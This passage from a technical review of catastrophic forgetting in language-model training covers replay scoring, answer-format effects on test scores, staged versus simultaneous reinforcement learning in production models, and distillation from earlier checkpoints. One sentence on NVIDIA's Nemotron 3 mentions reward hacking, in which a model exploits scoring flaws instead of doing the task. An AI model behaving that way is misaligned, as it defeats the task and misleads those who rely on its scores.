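The specialist is a copy of the model that has already trained on the new material without any protection against forgetting. A new text's score is its current loss minus the specialist's loss, which estimates how much the model can still learn from it. An old text's score is the rise in its loss, which measures how much the model has forgotten. The highest-scoring texts of either kind fill the batch. For example, a new legal text with a current loss of 2.4 and a specialist loss of 1.9 scores 0.5. An old maths text whose loss has risen from 0.9 to 1.6 scores 0.7, so it is chosen before the legal text. An old web page whose loss has risen from 2.0 to 2.1 scores 0.1 and is probably left out.

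Every old text starts with a score of zero, so the model trains almost entirely on new material at first. The replay share rises as the model forgets, and reached 19% to 32% by the end of the runs. When Nemotron-Nano-12B, a model with 12 billion weights, trained on German, the kinds of old text most vulnerable to forgetting were replayed up to 2.1 times as often as their share of the store would predict.

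On legal text, the same model forgot 43% less than with a fixed replay share of 10% and learned the new material equally well. Its loss on general text rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125, and its scores on multiple-choice tests fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7. Letting old and new texts compete mattered more than choosing good examples within a fixed share. When Thede and colleagues kept the average replay share the same but fixed it in advance, the model learned less and forgot more.

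The advantage was smaller with Qwen3.5. Its pretraining data are not public, so Thede and colleagues replayed Nemotron's data instead. The table shows results for the 9-billion-parameter version on German. Lower is better in every column.

| Training | Loss on German | Increase in loss on general text | Drop on multiple-choice tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 1.793 | 0.419 | 10.8 points |
| Fixed share of 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 points |
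| Adjusted share | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 points |

Here the fixed share retained more by both measures, and the adjusted share learned German slightly better. The method therefore finds a reasonable compromise in one run, but a trainer who can try several fixed shares may find one that suits their needs better. The method also needs extra computation to train the specialist and score the candidates, though a smaller model can do this work. When a four-billion-weight model chose the training texts for one with 35 billion weights, the larger model did about as well as with a fixed 32% share.

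The method needs fewer trial runs but no less storage, since it chooses from a large store of old text. It could fail with a very small buffer, because a model that has memorised the stored examples would appear to have forgotten nothing. Reinforcement learning would also need a different score, because rewards from different environments don't share a scale. Shen and colleagues use a simple version of the same idea, prioritising prompts with a low recent success rate for replay.

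### When a broken answer format looks like forgetting

Automatic tests usually accept an answer only if a program can read it. The model may have to put a number in a box, call a tool in an exact syntax or stop at the right moment. If it loses that habit, its score can drop to zero while most of the skill survives. The measured accuracy is roughly

share of answers the program can read × accuracy of those answers

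A model that is right 45% of the time would score 15% if only a third of its answers were readable.

Wang and colleagues used distillation to restore the search skill after the e-commerce stage. With the usual KL divergence from student to teacher, the share of valid answers fell to zero, every answer ran until the length limit cut it off, and the test score was zero, although the model still found some of the right documents. The teacher had given very low probabilities to a few of the student's tokens, including the ones that end an answer, so the student learned to keep going. Adding KL divergence in the opposite direction wherever the teacher was uncertain fixed the problem and raised the search score to 48.4. But the e-commerce score fell from 34.0 to 15.8, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of that skill as largely preserved.

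Answer format may also explain part of the main result in *ACLArena*. Accuracy on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 79.2% to 67.3% after the e-commerce stage, then rose to 79.5% after the instruction-following stage. The instruction-following stage taught the model to obey explicit constraints on its answers, so it more likely restored the model's way of answering than its knowledge. The partial recovery in search could have the same cause, but the test scores alone can't distinguish a recovered format from a recovered skill.

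Other tests can mislead in similar ways. AlfWorld replies "Nothing happens" to every invalid command, so an agent that has picked up the command style of another environment may fail at chores it still understands. Some Qwen models write nonsense after a correct final answer, and Shen and colleagues cut this text off before scoring.

Even a loss measured directly on text can rise without any forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* therefore gives each collection of text its own opening marker. With one shared marker, a model fine-tuned on mathematics would predict mathematical text at the start of every document, which would raise its loss on the first words of ordinary text.

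A trainer can check for formatting errors by recording the share of parseable answers separately from their accuracy, or by scoring a sample of answers with a more lenient parser. The trainer can also show the expected format in the prompt and test again. If the score recovers, a small amount of replay aimed at the format may be enough, whereas restoring a lost skill would need examples that cover the environment itself.

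## Reports from production language models and industrial systems

The language-model experiments in the previous section used at most five environments in sequence. Developers of released models train in more environments with far more computation, and their technical reports are the main evidence about forgetting at that scale. These reports describe recipes and final scores in detail, but they rarely include comparison runs that would show which part of a recipe prevented forgetting.

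### How one model trains in many environments

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns from a broad set of example answers, and then use reinforcement learning. Each reinforcement-learning environment supplies prompts and a way to score the answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how scoring differs between environments. A simple rule can check a maths answer almost instantly, code has to be run against tests, and chat answers are scored by a reward model, a second network that has learned human preferences.

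Reward scales cause less trouble here than they did for the Atari agents, because the usual method, GRPO, compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt. Many versions also divide by the spread within the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, whether a correct answer earns 1 point or 100.

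Wang and colleagues make one weight update from each batch of new answers and then discard the batch, so they keep no buffer of old answers. Because the model that wrote the answers is always the one that learns from them, the trainer doesn't need the kind of correction that CLEAR applies to old actions. They report that training this way is more stable and more accurate.

The prompts remain available, however, and the current model can answer them again at any time. Software tasks also need a working copy of the program and its tests, but developers can keep these too. The Chinese company Z.ai built more than 10,000 such environments for GLM-5, an open-weight model it released in February 2026. The computation needed to write new answers limits replay, as in the experiments that limited training steps instead of storage.

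Some production systems hold answers for a short time. An agent may take much longer on some software tasks than others, so the GLM-5 developers let the model keep writing answers while training continues. As a result, some answers come from slightly older versions of the model. The trainer drops an answer if the oldest version that contributed to it is too many updates behind, and it ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since it was written. This buffer exists to keep the hardware busy, and its rules remove old data.

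Training in every environment at once doesn't guarantee that each one keeps its share. Many developers discard prompts for which all the answers earn the same reward. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, point out that this changes the mixture:

effective share ∝ intended share × fraction of prompts with mixed results

Suppose four environments each supply a quarter of the prompts. The model gets mixed results on 80% of prompts in a new environment, on 40% in two others, and on 10% in one that it has almost mastered. The effective shares are then 47%, 24%, 24% and 6%. Because the almost mastered environment's share falls from 25% to 6%, the model can forget it even when the set of problems is fixed.

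### All environments at once or in stages

NVIDIA (2025) trained Nemotron 3, a family of open-weight models, simultaneously in all its environments, which cover maths, science, competitive programming, software engineering, search, chat, tool use and long documents. The company had trained its earlier models on different tasks in separate stages, which often weakened some skills. It found simultaneous training more stable, better overall and less prone to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task.

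The supporting evidence is a chart showing test scores rising steadily during one training run of Nemotron 3 Nano, the smallest model. The chart includes no staged run for comparison, and the earlier staged models had different architectures, so other changes could explain part of the improvement.

In the same month, another NVIDIA team described the opposite approach. Wang and colleagues trained models with 8 and 14 billion weights in five stages: human preferences in chat, instruction following, maths, competitive programming and software engineering. Within a stage, answers have similar lengths and checking times, so fast maths checks don't have to wait for slow code tests. Each stage can also have its own settings. Wang and colleagues give four reasons to expect little forgetting:

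- The model produces its own training data, so it keeps practising old behaviour that still earns rewards.
- Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward and doesn't force the model to reproduce particular answers, so it overwrites less than supervised training.
- Rewards in different environments mostly agree, since they all favour accurate and useful answers. Forgetting is likelier when rewards conflict on similar prompts, for example when one favours short answers and another favours detailed reasoning.
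- The stages use different prompts and run from general skills to specialised ones.

The argument about self-produced data is weaker than it looks. The model answers coding prompts with code, so training on them may never exercise its chat skills. The simulated car that learned to park with PPO also produced all its own data, yet it lost the ability to park perpendicularly as soon as training moved on. The point about supervised training has better support, because ACLArena traced most of the weight change in its tool-using stages to supervised examples. The team's own experience also supports the point about conflict. When they left maths prompts in the chat stage, where the reward model judged the answers less reliably than a rule would, the score on the AIME 2025 maths competition fell by 2%.

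Wang and colleagues report that later stages rarely lowered earlier scores. Over the whole pipeline, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 56.7% to 71.1% on a competitive programming test, and from 70.0 to 87.9 on ArenaHard, a chat test that mainly reflects the first stage. But these overall gains don't measure forgetting, because a skill that gained 25 points in its own stage and lost seven later would still show a gain of 18.

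*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, March 2026), a later paper in the same line of work, was more cautious. It found that a well-chosen training order reduces forgetting but doesn't eliminate drift as the number of environments grows. Some training stages shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt its maths, and training on human preferences partly conflicted with instruction following.

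Instruction-following training weakened chat quality, while chat training hardly affected instruction following, so the developers moved instruction following first and let the later chat stage repair the damage. They also combined science questions, tool use and structured output in one stage after finding that these tasks didn't harm one another. The GLM-5 developers likewise mixed maths, science, code and tool-assisted reasoning in one stage and saw steady gains in all four, then trained agent skills and general chat separately. Developers often mix compatible environments in one stage and train conflicting ones separately.

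Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron-Cascade 2 allow a rough comparison, because both start from the same pretrained model with 30 billion weights.

| Test | Nemotron 3 Nano, all at once | Nemotron-Cascade 2, in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 89.1 | 92.4 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 68.3 | 87.2 |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 71.5 | 82.9 |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.8 | 50.2 |
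| Customer-service tools (τ²-Bench) | 49.0 | 58.9 |
| Tool calling (BFCL v4) | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| Translation from English (WMT24++) | 86.2 | 84.1 |

The staged model did better on most tests, although NVIDIA's preference for simultaneous training would suggest the opposite. Yang and colleagues also used different supervised data and added a distillation stage, so the table shows that staged training can produce a strong model, but not that the stages caused the improvement.

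### Distilling from the model's own earlier versions

Developers who train in stages have often added on-policy distillation to recover what the stages erased. GLM-5's training ends with such a stage, which works as follows:

1. The developers save the model at the end of the supervised stage, the reasoning stage and the general chat stage. These copies become the teachers.
2. The trainer draws prompts from the data on which each teacher trained and mixes them in chosen proportions.
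3. The latest model, the student, answers each prompt once.
4. The teacher for that prompt reads the answer and reports the probability it would have given each token.
5. The trainer updates the student with the usual reinforcement-learning loss, but replaces the advantage with

advantage of a token = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is 0.18 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.61 and training makes it less likely. The advantage is zero when both probabilities are the same.

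Distillation needs only one answer per prompt because the teacher supplies the comparison, whereas GRPO has to compare several answers to each prompt. GLM-5's reasoning stage used 32. With distillation, the same number of answers can therefore cover 32 times as many prompts, which helps when a trainer must replay many old environments.

In Nemotron-Cascade 2, distillation comes in the middle of the training sequence. Yang and colleagues chose a strong earlier copy of the model as the teacher for each group of skills. The maths teacher was the model from before any reinforcement learning, which implies that the early stages had made the model worse at maths. The other teachers were a copy trained on human preferences and one saved after the instruction-following and mixed stages.

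In a maths-only test, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, which matched the teacher. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 91.0 after 25 steps. On the hard prompts in ArenaHard, 52 steps of distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of training on human preferences reached 80.7. The second comparison doesn't count the training needed to produce the teacher, which had itself been trained on human preferences. Distillation is a fast way to copy a skill from a saved model, but that model has to be trained first.

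In this recipe, four more training stages follow distillation: human preferences, long documents, competitive programming and software engineering. No later distillation stage repairs any drift they cause, whereas GLM-5 does its distillation after all its other stages.

### Multi-teacher distillation compared with the alternatives

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most controlled comparison among these reports. Its method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, avoids training one model on the domains in turn. Ma, Wei and colleagues fine-tune a starting model on broad data, then train a separate copy of it by reinforcement learning in each domain. These specialists can train at the same time, each with its own settings. Another copy of the starting model, the student, then learns from all the specialists at once.

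Each batch contains 2,048 prompts, of which 35% are maths, 35% instruction following and 30% software engineering. The student answers each prompt, and the trainer sends the answer to the specialist for that prompt's domain. The loss is the KL divergence from student to specialist, averaged over the tokens of the answer:

L = average over tokens of KL(π ‖ π_d)

π is the student's distribution over the next token, and π_d is that of its teacher, the specialist for domain d. In practice, the trainer uses the same single-token advantage as GLM-5 and limits it to between −5 and 5. Without the limit, a token to which the student gives a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.0001 would have an advantage of −8.5. Such extreme values taught the search model in ACLArena never to finish its answers.

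Ma and colleagues compared five approaches, all starting from the same Qwen3-30B-A3B model after supervised training. The table shows how much of each specialist's gain the combined model achieved, where 0% means performance equal to the starting model's and 100% means performance equal to the specialist's.

| Method | Maths | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
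| All domains in one reinforcement-learning run | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Domains in stages | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Supervised training on the specialists' answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Average of the specialists' weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Weighted sum of the specialists' weight changes | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

The two merging methods in the table are variants of one approach, but their results differ greatly, so how well weight merging works depends heavily on the recipe.

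The staged run trained on instruction following, then maths, then software. Its maths score declined during the software stage, which looks like forgetting. Its software score also fell short of the specialist's. Forgetting can't explain that shortfall because software came last, so the staged model had apparently become a slower learner as well. Ma and colleagues tested only this order, and Yang and colleagues found that order matters.

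The evidence that distillation beats a single mixed run is much weaker than the evidence that it beats staged training. On maths, distillation and mixed training differ by less than 0.2 points of actual accuracy. Most of the difference in the average comes from software engineering, where distillation solved 50.4% of tasks and mixed training 48.8%. Each model attempted each of the 500 tasks once, so the gap is eight tasks and could easily be chance.

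Distillation levelled off after about 25,000 instruction-following answers and 30,000 software answers, while mixed training needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. But the specialists had already trained on about 150,000 to 175,000 answers each, so distillation saves no computation overall. It does let teams work in parallel and restart one specialist without disturbing the others.

The teachers need to resemble the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced the maths specialist with Qwen3-235B, a larger and stronger model from outside the training run, the student ended slightly worse at maths than the starting model. With a second version of the loss, which uses the teacher's 64 most likely tokens instead of the one the student sampled, the student's maths score fell below 1%. The outside teacher's probabilities started almost five times as far from the student's, so the teacher assigned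 low probability to much of what the student wrote. This is a reason to keep the model's own earlier versions for recovering old skills this way, even if better models are available.

In a follow-up round, Ma and colleagues trained new maths and instruction-following specialists from the finished student and distilled them back into that student. They used no software tasks in that round, and the software score fell only slightly, from 50.4% to 50.2%. This is a small test, with one unreplayed domain and one round, but the result is consistent with the other evidence that on-policy training from a nearby teacher causes little forgetting.

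The method also worked on MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights. It matched or beat its specialists on five of seven tests, but scored 2.2 points lower on instruction following and 0.8 points lower on software engineering. Neither experiment covers more than five domains. With a hundred environments, a batch of 2,048 prompts would hold about 20 from each, and the trainer would need a specialist for each environment or group of similar environments.

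### When developers cannot replay the original data

In *Pailitao-MMSearch*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned Qwen3 into a shopping search model for Alibaba's Taobao platform by training it on about 800 million samples about products and customers' behaviour. They had no access to Qwen3's pretraining data, but they mixed in a small proportion of general conversation that resembled the original training data. The model still became noticeably worse at following instructions, reasoning and holding a conversation.

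Their remedy uses the original Qwen3 as a teacher. The shopping model answers general prompts, and the loss penalises it for departing from the original model's probabilities while shopping tasks continue:

L = L_shopping + μ · KL(student ‖ original model)

The strength of the penalty is μ. The trainer needs general prompts but none of the original text, and this stage used only two million samples. Ye and colleagues then averaged the weights from before and after the stage equally to get the final model. They don't explain this choice, but a likely reason is that the model had lost some of its shopping knowledge during distillation.

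A later stage distils several specialists together by adding up the student's divergence from all of them, whereas multi-teacher distillation sends each answer to one teacher. If one teacher gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and an equally weighted teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the loss is lowest when the student gives each token 0.5. Sending each prompt to a single teacher avoids this compromise between conflicting environments, which the theory section describes.

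Ye and colleagues report that the distillation stage restored the model's ability to follow instructions. In live tests on Taobao, the system raised sales value by up to 13.6% over the previous search system. The sales figure measures the whole product, so it isn't evidence that the model kept its general skills.

### Uneven changes in a multilingual model

A model's scores on standard benchmarks can rise while skills that nobody rewarded decline. Raj and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages. Forty steps of reinforcement learning on maths, structured output, office tools and multiple-choice questions raised its score on a maths test by 36 points. None of the rewards depended on answering in the user's language. The model's score on XQuAD, a test of finding an answer in a passage, rose from 67 to 79 in English but fell from 37 to 17 in Indian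 languages. On the Indian-language test, the share of its answers written in English rose from 9% to 92%.

Part of the maths gain also came from better formatting. The share of answers in the expected box rose from 55% to 92%, while accuracy among boxed answers barely changed.

A sibling model started from the same supervised version but also trained on instruction following in Indian languages, with a reward for using the right language. It recovered the lost Indian-language scores. It scored 26.9 points higher than the first model on a simulated telecom customer-service test and 10.6 points lower on SWE-bench Verified. Because the two models trained separately, these differences show that different mixtures of environments favour different skills, but they are not evidence that either model forgot.

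Raj and colleagues link the contrast to the training environment, where the model made one tool call and then waited for the result. This suits a conversation but slows an agent that should start several actions at once. On tests that expected simultaneous calls, the sibling scored close to zero. When given another turn, it supplied the missing call in 95 of 96 cases, so it had kept most of the skill but changed the format of its calls.

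The model needed some replay even to keep its existing good behavior. When the researchers trained only on Indian-language prompts, it began to answer English questions in Indian scripts, so they kept about 10% English prompts in the final mixture.

Their clearest example of forgetting comes from a later round, in which twenty steps of training against a reward model cut the sibling model's Indian-language XQuAD score from 50.4 to 17.7. The reward model had access to the whole answer, so a reward that covers a behaviour doesn't necessarily protect it. Twenty steps of distillation from the saved earlier version then raised the score to 47.1. This is one run and one test, but all three scores come from the same line of training.

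### What developers' reports can establish

These reports are good evidence that forgetting is a practical problem at scale. The GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 reports both describe losses serious enough to justify an extra training stage, even though the developers had an incentive to present their pipelines as smooth. The reports also show that certain recipes are workable, since the resulting models perform well.

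Reports on production models are poor evidence about the causes of forgetting. A production run changes the data, rewards, order and settings together, and developers rarely repeat it with only one change. They may also choose the order of stages and the best saved versions using the same kinds of test whose results they later publish. Losses outside those tests go unreported. Raj and colleagues, for example, would have missed the loss in Indian-language reading scores if they had tested only in English. A lack of reported forgetting is therefore weak evidence that a model kept its skills.

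Raj and colleagues at first compared their trained model with the wrong supervised version. The error made a summarisation score appear to fall by 10.9 points when it had risen by 5.8, and it inflated the gain on AIME 2025 from 1.5 points to 40. Nearly all the baseline scores looked as expected, and only the recorded location of the model file revealed the mistake. Measuring forgetting across many saved versions requires an exact record of which version produced each score.

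### Predicting machine faults at Bosch

In industrial systems, the environments can be different products. Researchers tested a remedy for forgetting on five years of data from a high-volume Bosch production line. The task was predictive maintenance, which uses sensor readings to anticipate faults. The data covered 25 product configurations, a much longer sequence than the ten or fewer tasks in the tests of pretrained robot models.

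Their method stores no old examples and instead reconstructs them from the network's weights. When a classifier trains for long enough, its weights tend towards a point that separates the classes by the widest possible margin. For simple networks with two classes, the weights there satisfy, up to a scale factor,

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, and λᵢ is zero except for the examples closest to the boundary between classes. Because the trainer knows the weights, it can search for inputs that make the equation hold. These inputs resemble old training data, and the trainer mixes them with data from the current product. Existing methods for reducing forgetting can also use the reconstructed examples.

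The method lowered cost indicators by more than 40%. Few academic tests use a real sequence of environments and a measure that matters to a company, as this one does. However, the result comes from one company's internal data, and the saving depends on how that company weighs a missed fault against a false alarm. The configurations also produce similar sensor readings for the same kind of prediction, so the environments differ much less than chess and web programming do. Reconstruction is harder when the inputs are complex, because the search must recover many more values. The result also supports the point from the image experiments that deleting old data doesn't remove it from a trained network.
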